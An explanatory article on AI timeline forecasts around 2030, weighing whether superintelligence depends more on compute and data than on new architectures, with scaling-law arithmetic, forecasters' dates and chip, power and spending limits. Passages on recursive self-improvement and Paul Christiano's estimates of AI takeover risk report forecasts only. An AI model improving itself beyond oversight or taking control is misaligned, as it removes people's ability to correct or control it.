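# AI timelines around 2030, and whether superintelligence depends on compute and data more than on new architectures

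## What is being forecast, and what compute, data and architecture mean

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level machines would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s. All three based their forecasts on computing power, estimating how many operations per second a human brain performs and when machines would match it. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI full time, rates these early predictions as surprisingly good for their time.

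As of late 2026, many AI timeline forecasts give dates of 2030 or earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field will exist by 2030 and might exist in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said it was most of a decade away. His reason is that AI is about to take over AI research, and that automated researchers will then make many years of progress in one. The usual reply is that any researcher needs computers to run experiments on and data to train with, and that cleverness is a poor substitute for either. This section explains what is being forecast and what goes into improving an AI system.

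### The milestones

The AI Futures Project dates five milestones, which run from easiest to hardest:

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | All of a leading AI company's programming, so well that the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the company's research too, so well that the company would sooner have only the AI than only the best human researchers in the world |
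| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outdo the company's best human researcher by twice the margin that separates that person from the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Outdo the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

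The superhuman researcher differs from the automated coder mostly in "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from their results. The higher milestones are less well grounded, because the group models research ability in detail but concedes that the way it translates this into general ability is very rough.

AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no fixed place on this ladder. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines it in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the term for top-expert-dominating AI, a much higher standard. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes his meaning from an essay that describes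 a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. "Superintelligence" also varies in meaning. Patel's version is nearly identical to top-expert-dominating AI, while the AI Futures Project reserves the word for something well above that.

So two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still name different years, and one person can name different years for different milestones. Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034. He gives a median of four more years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a median of ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Adding these medians puts the later milestones at roughly 2038 and 2044, though adding medians is only a rough guide. The milestone also matters over much shorter spans. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead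 and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, all the forecasters think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, but the chances they give for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Real disagreements can also look larger than they are when forecasts are about different events. In November 2026 Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for later dates. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both were also asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they agreed that this was not a huge difference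 and that either probability justified serious preparation.

### Reading a forecast

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. In 2026, Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The probability per year is highest before 2027, then averages about 3.6 percentage points between 2027 and 2034 and about 2.3 between 2034 and 2045. The remaining 25% covers all later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

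AGI is as likely to arrive before the median, 2034, as after it. The mode is the most likely year, and in a lopsided distribution like Alexander's it comes well before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year for the central estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

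In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, forecast a 10% chance of full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is five years before the median, while his 90% date is more than fifty years after it. This asymmetry makes sense because progress can only go so much faster than expected, whereas an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for a very long time. With a range this wide, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, so AGI in either 2028 or 2044 would not refute Alexander's.

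Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question and the conditions assumed, even among people who agree about the technology. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also shifted a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability. Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters have given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who shares their technical views but expects governments to intervene should name a later year.

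### How training works

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has many billions. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the fragment that comes next. The training program measures how far the prediction is from the real continuation, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly and moves on to the next stretch. In later stages, the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can grade, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and engineers count the total in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of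 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

Compute is arithmetic, which companies use for the final training run, for running finished models for customers, and for testing new ideas in experiments. The experiments matter most for the dispute over self-improvement. Data is whatever the network learns from, such as web pages, books, examples that people write for this purpose, and increasingly problems with checkable answers, together with the model's own successful attempts at them. Architecture is what the network's parts compute and how they connect. Today's language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that displaced the LSTM, which read text one step at a time.

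Forecasters usually use "better algorithm" to mean any change that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. This is broader than the everyday sense, which suggests a new design such as the transformer. A new architecture counts, but so do a better schedule for updating the parameters, filtering low-quality text out of web data, and writing better practice problems. The AI Futures Project reports that in most of its simulations, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software. But it does not model data separately and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. An unknown part of the "software" progress is therefore better data, so the result does not by itself show that new ideas matter more than resources. Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make his dates slightly later.

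### Scaling laws and effective compute

Networks trained by one recipe at different sizes tend to improve along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. A simple version is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the model's error, C is the training compute, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then divides the removable part of the error by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which is a fall of 11%. To get another 11% the developer needs ten times as much again. Equal steps forward cost equal multiples of compute, which is why people in the field count in factors of ten. The formula presumes that model size and data grow along with the compute. It also describes prediction error, and how a given drop in error translates into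 useful skills is a separate and harder matter.

A better recipe shifts the whole curve, so a developer can reach the same error with less compute. Effective compute accounts for both kinds of improvement by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a training run uses 10 times as many operations as an earlier one and a recipe that is 5 times as efficient, it has 50 times the effective compute. With the old recipe, the developer would have needed 50 times as many operations as the earlier run to do as well.

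Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor's share of the gain can be calculated. The base-10 logarithm of a fiftyfold gain is about 1.7, of which the extra operations contribute 1.0 and the recipe 0.7, or about two fifths. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on this arithmetic. It tracks ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark tests, and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points.

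"Five times as efficient" means that a recipe needs a fifth of the compute to reach the same ability, so the figure depends on how one measures ability. A recipe that halves the compute needed for good programming may do nothing for translation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures forecast from August, acknowledges this and adds that the idea that a single number for training compute determines a model's ability looks increasingly shaky. Multiplying compute by the efficiency figure also assumes that a recipe gives the same advantage to small and large runs, which is false for some important innovations.

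### Self-improvement

The idea that AI might speed up its own development is older than any of these measurements. The statistician I. J. Good published what the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was more tentative about the means. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" but declined to guess what principles its successors might devise.

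Good's argument goes from a better designer to a better machine without considering what the designer has to work with. His loop is now called recursive self-improvement, a term that covers several routes that differ in what they require. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop, in which AI finds better training methods, from a chip technology loop, in which it designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which it helps to make more of them. Software can change in weeks, but new chips need factories, which take time to build. A software intelligence explosion happens if the software loop alone produces accelerating progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

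AI self-improvement accelerates only if each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about four and a half years. They take ten years at a steady pace, and 33 if each doubling takes 25% longer than the last. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the pace depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and how quickly AI gets better at finding them. Its simulations range from artificial superintelligence arriving a few months after the superhuman AI researcher to rapid self-improvement stalling until more compute arrives.

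Some critics doubt that recursive self-improvement would sustain itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares it to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker. The objection is essentially about data, since Salvaggio argues that many copies of one model, trained on the same material, will converge on the same ideas unless an outside source adds variety.

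### The claim in two forms

The claim that superintelligence depends on compute and data more than on new architectures has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that compute and data explain most of the gains in AI ability. The strong form is that no algorithmic discovery could produce superintelligence without much more compute and data.

The weak form concerns shares of total progress, so studies of past progress can test it, though the answer depends on how contributions are classified. The claim looks stronger if cleaner training text counts as data rather than as algorithmic progress. The strong form is about what is possible, and a single discovery could overturn it. Evidence for one form is not necessarily evidence for the other. Compute might account for nine tenths of all progress to date, while some untried method would work on a modest cluster. Or algorithms might account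 for most of the progress, but each might have helped only once the hardware was large enough. In that case the weak form would fail, but the strong form could still hold.

Whether 2030 is feasible also depends on how much compute "much more" means. Developers raised training compute nearly seventyfold in the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that pace, needing ten times more would cause little delay, but needing a million times more would rule out 2030.

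Many informed people commit to neither form. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, treats progress as an unknown function of research talent and compute, and nobody has seen how that function behaves when there is far more talent than compute. He thinks self-improvement might then stall completely or take off, and calls this one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast.

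## The case that automated AI research brings superintelligence by 2030

Patel argues, mostly from the recent history of AI in mathematics, that automated researchers will bring superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project follows much the same reasoning but uses a simulation to estimate dates, and its forecasters moved their dates much earlier in November 2026.

### The argument from mathematics

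Patel argued the other side in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He considered AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does, a huge bottleneck. He changed his mind in 2026, which he attributes to three months of debating the question and watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to check.

Mathematics impressed Patel most. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. By that autumn an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium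 Prize problems, in 88 hours. Two years before writing the essay, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why models with so much knowledge of so many fields never combined it to make a discovery. They were now doing so in mathematics, with hundreds of important results.

Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory far more than settling one more conjecture. AI companies want models that are more capable or cheaper to train, and they can adopt a method that works without knowing why. Patel thinks deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Trying many possible improvements, with great persistence and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, would therefore be far more useful in AI than in mathematics. His examples include the transformer, which he thinks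 people could have invented two years earlier.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He concludes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. The compressed year of progress behind his 2030 date would start at that point.

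The analogy fits some kinds of AI research better than others. In mathematics, a system can fail at most open problems and still produce hundreds of results, and it hardly matters which problems it solves. Making training cheaper is similar, since a company benefits from any saving. But to add a specific missing ability, such as continual learning, the company needs to solve one particular problem, and persistence may not be enough. Failed attempts also waste more resources in AI research. A wrong proof wastes only the computing time the model spent on it, whereas testing a new training method takes additional computing time, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one.

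### How the AI Futures Project arrives at dates

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then better AI and faster research drive each other forward. To predict when AI will automate coding, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder. Nobody can measure that, so they pick a quantity that rises with AI's ability, guess what value it will have when AI can do all the coding, and extrapolate the trend to that value.

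Until the summer of 2026 they relied on the time horizon, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An AI with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert two hours. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% time horizon doubled about every three and a half months in 2025.

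*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that time horizons have huge weaknesses as a basis for dates. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will steepen, which greatly affects the predicted date. The tasks used to measure horizons are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to grade them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that horizons in real work are far shorter. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

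In August 2026 the forecasters added two alternatives. The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u, its gain doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, then the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

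Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

If present uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study whose figures METR considers too low, the formula's date moves a year later, to spring 2029. A doubling time of ten months moves it to early 2030, and both changes together move it to early 2032. The evidence for the doubling time is thin and comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, those surveys imply a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened it partly because one unusually strong model had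 inflated the recent trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of deference to colleagues.

The other alternative is to extrapolate from revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year in August. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they guess a company would have when it reached the automated coder. They expect revenue growth to slow, so they use five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold.

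Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he supplied the inputs to each method. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but they say a subconscious wish to confirm their existing views may have influenced them.

Once the forecasters have set the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives, they run the simulation forward. As AI improves, it takes over a rising share of coding tasks, which lets the company run more experiments until chips become the constraint. AI's research taste also improves, which has a large effect in the model because the forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. Better research makes the software more efficient, which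 raises effective compute and so improves the AI that does the research. Since August, the model has also accounted for the time it takes to train a new AI with each improved method, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. It leaves out any speed-up in designing and making chips, which would make such a takeoff more likely.

### The revisions of 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was the group's best-known forecast before this model. In the scenario that Alexander outlined in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to give AI research a substantial boost. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the forecasters now expected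 less help from AI before automation was complete. Then, during 2026, they moved their dates forward again. Their median dates for the automated coder were:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons that began in 2024, and METR had published an improved version of the measure, which showed an even faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus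 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that threefold cut brings the date forward by a little over six months, which is about a third of the shift in his median.

In August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Lifland adds time for undiscovered errors in the model, and his record gives him some reason to. When the model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he chose 2030, and he thinks the later date has held up better. Halstead makes a similar adjustment, lowering the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

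The November update was a larger change, making 2027 the likely year for the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

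Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of AI's recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also returned to the full model, kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, and got a median of February 2027.

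The February date deserves the least weight. The forecasters got it by taking a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong and keeping only the small fraction of its simulations that were fast enough to fit the data. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid that problem but depend heavily on a short run of data from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the low end would have justified a much smaller revision.

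The new estimate also turns the central mechanism of *AI 2027* from the scenario's weakest point as a forecast into its strongest, though on the basis of only one measurement. That mechanism is uplift, the acceleration due to AI, on which the intelligence explosion depends. Lifland and colleagues calculate that uplift is now five months ahead of the scenario, whereas earlier gradings had found it behind. One grading put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but a critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift stood at only 17% of the prediction. In August the group put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and still found uplift lagging.

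The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the evidence and agrees that timelines should shorten, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and he worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a deliberately cautious version of the model, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. In most of the simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The author suspects that existing trends would produce extremely powerful AI even without the complete automation of coding or the superhuman research taste that drive the larger model. The calculation assumes that compute and algorithms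 keep improving at the rates of early 2026, so it does not include the acceleration that METR later reported.

### Kokotajlo and Christiano in November 2026

In his debate with Ege Erdil, which Patel published on 27 November, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs, to disappear fairly quickly. He therefore sees a better than even chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

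The November forecasts imply a very short gap between automated AI research and AI expertise in nearly every other field. The AI Futures Project's forecasts range up to a 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Anyone who gives that figure must also give at least a 65% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then, because the researcher comes first. They must also believe that if the researcher arrives in 2027, AI will probably master nearly every other field by the end of that year.

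Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, is close to this view. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10% than 1%.

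Christiano's other widely quoted numbers are about takeover too. In the lectures printed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he called the risk of takeover within three years high, and compared it to a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest path. These numbers don't estimate when superintelligence will arrive, since it could arrive and remain under human control. Christiano also stressed that any number is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to go on. Like Patel, he expects rapid progress because AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already automated much of mathematics.

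The many people who moved to earlier dates in one month were reacting to much the same evidence, so their number is less telling than it might seem. Patel cites METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues name it as their main reason, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as a response to it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also helped Patel research and write his essay.

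### From research skill to general ability

An AI that is outstanding at AI research may be poor at law, surgery or running a company. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos.

His reply is that AI research produces better ways of learning, and these carry over from one task to another. Researchers designed the transformer to beat existing systems at translation, but it also turned out to be very good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems. The same models are now useful in many other fields. On this view, a narrow AI researcher that knows no law only needs to find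 a method by which some later model can learn it.

For this to work, automated researchers need measures of success that track general ability, and critics doubt that such measures exist. The methods these researchers find must also work in fields where good feedback is scarce or slow. An AI can attempt a coding problem a thousand times in an afternoon and find out at once whether each attempt succeeded, but it cannot do that with a business strategy or a course of medical treatment. Patel's examples show that a method invented for one task can prove general, but he picked them with hindsight, so we cannot infer from them how often this happens. Neither example shows that a method can work without plentiful data or clear feedback.

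Patel's forecast covers every field, so the slowest one determines the date. He is right that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at essentially everything, which supports his claim that improvements spread. But GPT-6's abilities are still very uneven, and another leap of the same size might leave them just as uneven at a higher level. That could have enormous consequences and still fall short of what he predicts for 2030.

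A discovery that let AI learn a new field from limited experience would avoid much of this difficulty. Patel still believes that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He described this as an obstacle in 2025, but he now expects automated researchers to overcome it. Kokotajlo likewise expects AI to become a flexible, fast learner only after progress has accelerated. Neither can point to a system that already learns this way, and AI's success in mathematics is the weakest guide to single, specific problems like this one.

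### Several years of progress in one

Patel's argument depends most on the claim that automated researchers will fit years of progress into one year. AI could match the best human researchers and still speed up progress only modestly if something other than research talent were limiting it. Erdil doubts that a fixed stock of chips could sustain an intelligence explosion, and he calls this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo.

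Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so the pace would have to average six times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues estimate the present acceleration from AI at 1.7 times. Much of the progress over those six years also came from growth in training compute. Companies could not add chips on that scale in one year, so better software would have to make up most of the difference. Patel's one-year version can therefore be right only if the strong form of the claim about compute and data is false.

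Superintelligence could still arrive by 2030 without so extreme a speedup. If AI matches the best human researchers by the end of 2027, progress at twice the historical pace would produce another advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6 by the end of 2030. Those three years would also leave time to build more chips. This forecast assumes that compute keeps growing and that another advance of that size would be enough to bring AI up to the level of the best human experts in its weakest fields.

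## The case from growing compute and spending, which may run out around 2030

AI could reach the level of top experts by 2030 without an explosion in the speed of research, if companies keep adding compute at roughly the present pace. Benjamin Todd makes this case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he published in March 2025 with 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, and updated in October 2026. By AGI he means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. He argues that AI improves because companies put exponentially more compute and research talent into it, and that neither can keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, so either AI can sustain its own progress by about then or progress slows markedly. He expects it to become clear which happens between 2028 and 2032.

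### Four ways to turn compute into ability

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, was the biggest source of progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. After that, the biggest source was reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Todd explains that reinforcement learning hardly worked before 2023 because models' individual steps were so unreliable that a long chain of them almost never reached a correct answer, which left almost no successful reasoning to strengthen.

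A trained model also gives better answers when it can work on them for longer. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully work on a problem for about a minute, and its successor o1 for the equivalent of an hour. The OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem produced over 100 billion fragments of text, which he equates to about a thousand years of human thought. Finally, agent software gives a model memory and tools to carry out a long task step by step. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal, since raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% per step raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

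Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic support Todd's claim that when one method slows down, researchers find another. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 scores only 137, although its loss is clearly lower than either's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published this comparison in December 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Pretraining has since picked up again. OpenAI's loss figures barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

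Todd expects at least one more new method by 2030, but the rapid gains from reinforcement learning depended on a one-time increase in its share of training compute. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of that compute, so companies could expand it much faster than their total supply. Reinforcement learning now uses most of their training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total.

### What four more years of growth would take

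The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Four more years of fourfold to fivefold annual growth would multiply that by 256 to 625, leading to runs of between 1.3 × 10²⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

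Costs rise more slowly than compute because chips improve. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, or 4.9 times as much after four years. Power needs also rise more slowly than compute. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so each watt delivered about a third more compute every year.

For a sense of scale, suppose one leading company expanded all its computing in step with these training runs from late 2026 to late 2030. Anthropic's bill for computing came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2026. Applying the growth rates to those figures gives:

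| After four years | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 256 times | 625 times |
| Spending | 52 times | 127 times |
| One company's yearly compute bill | $2.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
| Power | 81 times | 198 times |
| One company's data-centre power | 400–490 GW | 990–1,190 GW |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The entire United States has about 1,230 gigawatts of generating capacity. No company could reach the last figure in either column unless AI had already transformed the economy.

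The biggest training runs could keep growing for a while after total compute slows. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4's final run took a fifth of that and cost about $40 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $200 million, or half a percent of Anthropic's yearly compute bill, before allowing for cheaper chips. But AI companies need much of the rest of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that this "would be pretty irresponsible".

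Kaplan's disclosure is also evidence against a close link between the size of training runs and ability. Anthropic's models improved greatly after 2023, yet most of those it released in 2026 used less than five times GPT-4's training compute. Total compute is therefore a better indicator of a slowdown than the size of the largest run.

### Which limit comes first

The first limit may be the length of training runs, which has grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and accounts for roughly a third of the growth in their compute. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that companies will reach this length around 2027. Without longer runs, annual compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and growth over four years would drop from 625-fold to 163-fold. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, but the supply of chips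 is limited too.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's compute has grown faster than that because the company has taken a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that they will have about 80% within five years if they start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by about mid-2029.

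AI has also taken a growing share of chip production, and its chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. Todd points out that once that share doubles, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip output by 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computing power grows by 1.2 × 1.3, or a little over 50% a year. Todd estimates that progress that used to take companies two years would then take three to five.

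The scarcest component can change before then. In 2025, shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of AI chips, while there were enough of the dies that do the arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Companies can relieve these shortages within a few years, but the lithography machines are much harder to replace.

Electricity is easier to buy. At current levels of chip sales, AI will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would raise that to 40% or more. Building enough power plants to supply that would take years, and building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it.

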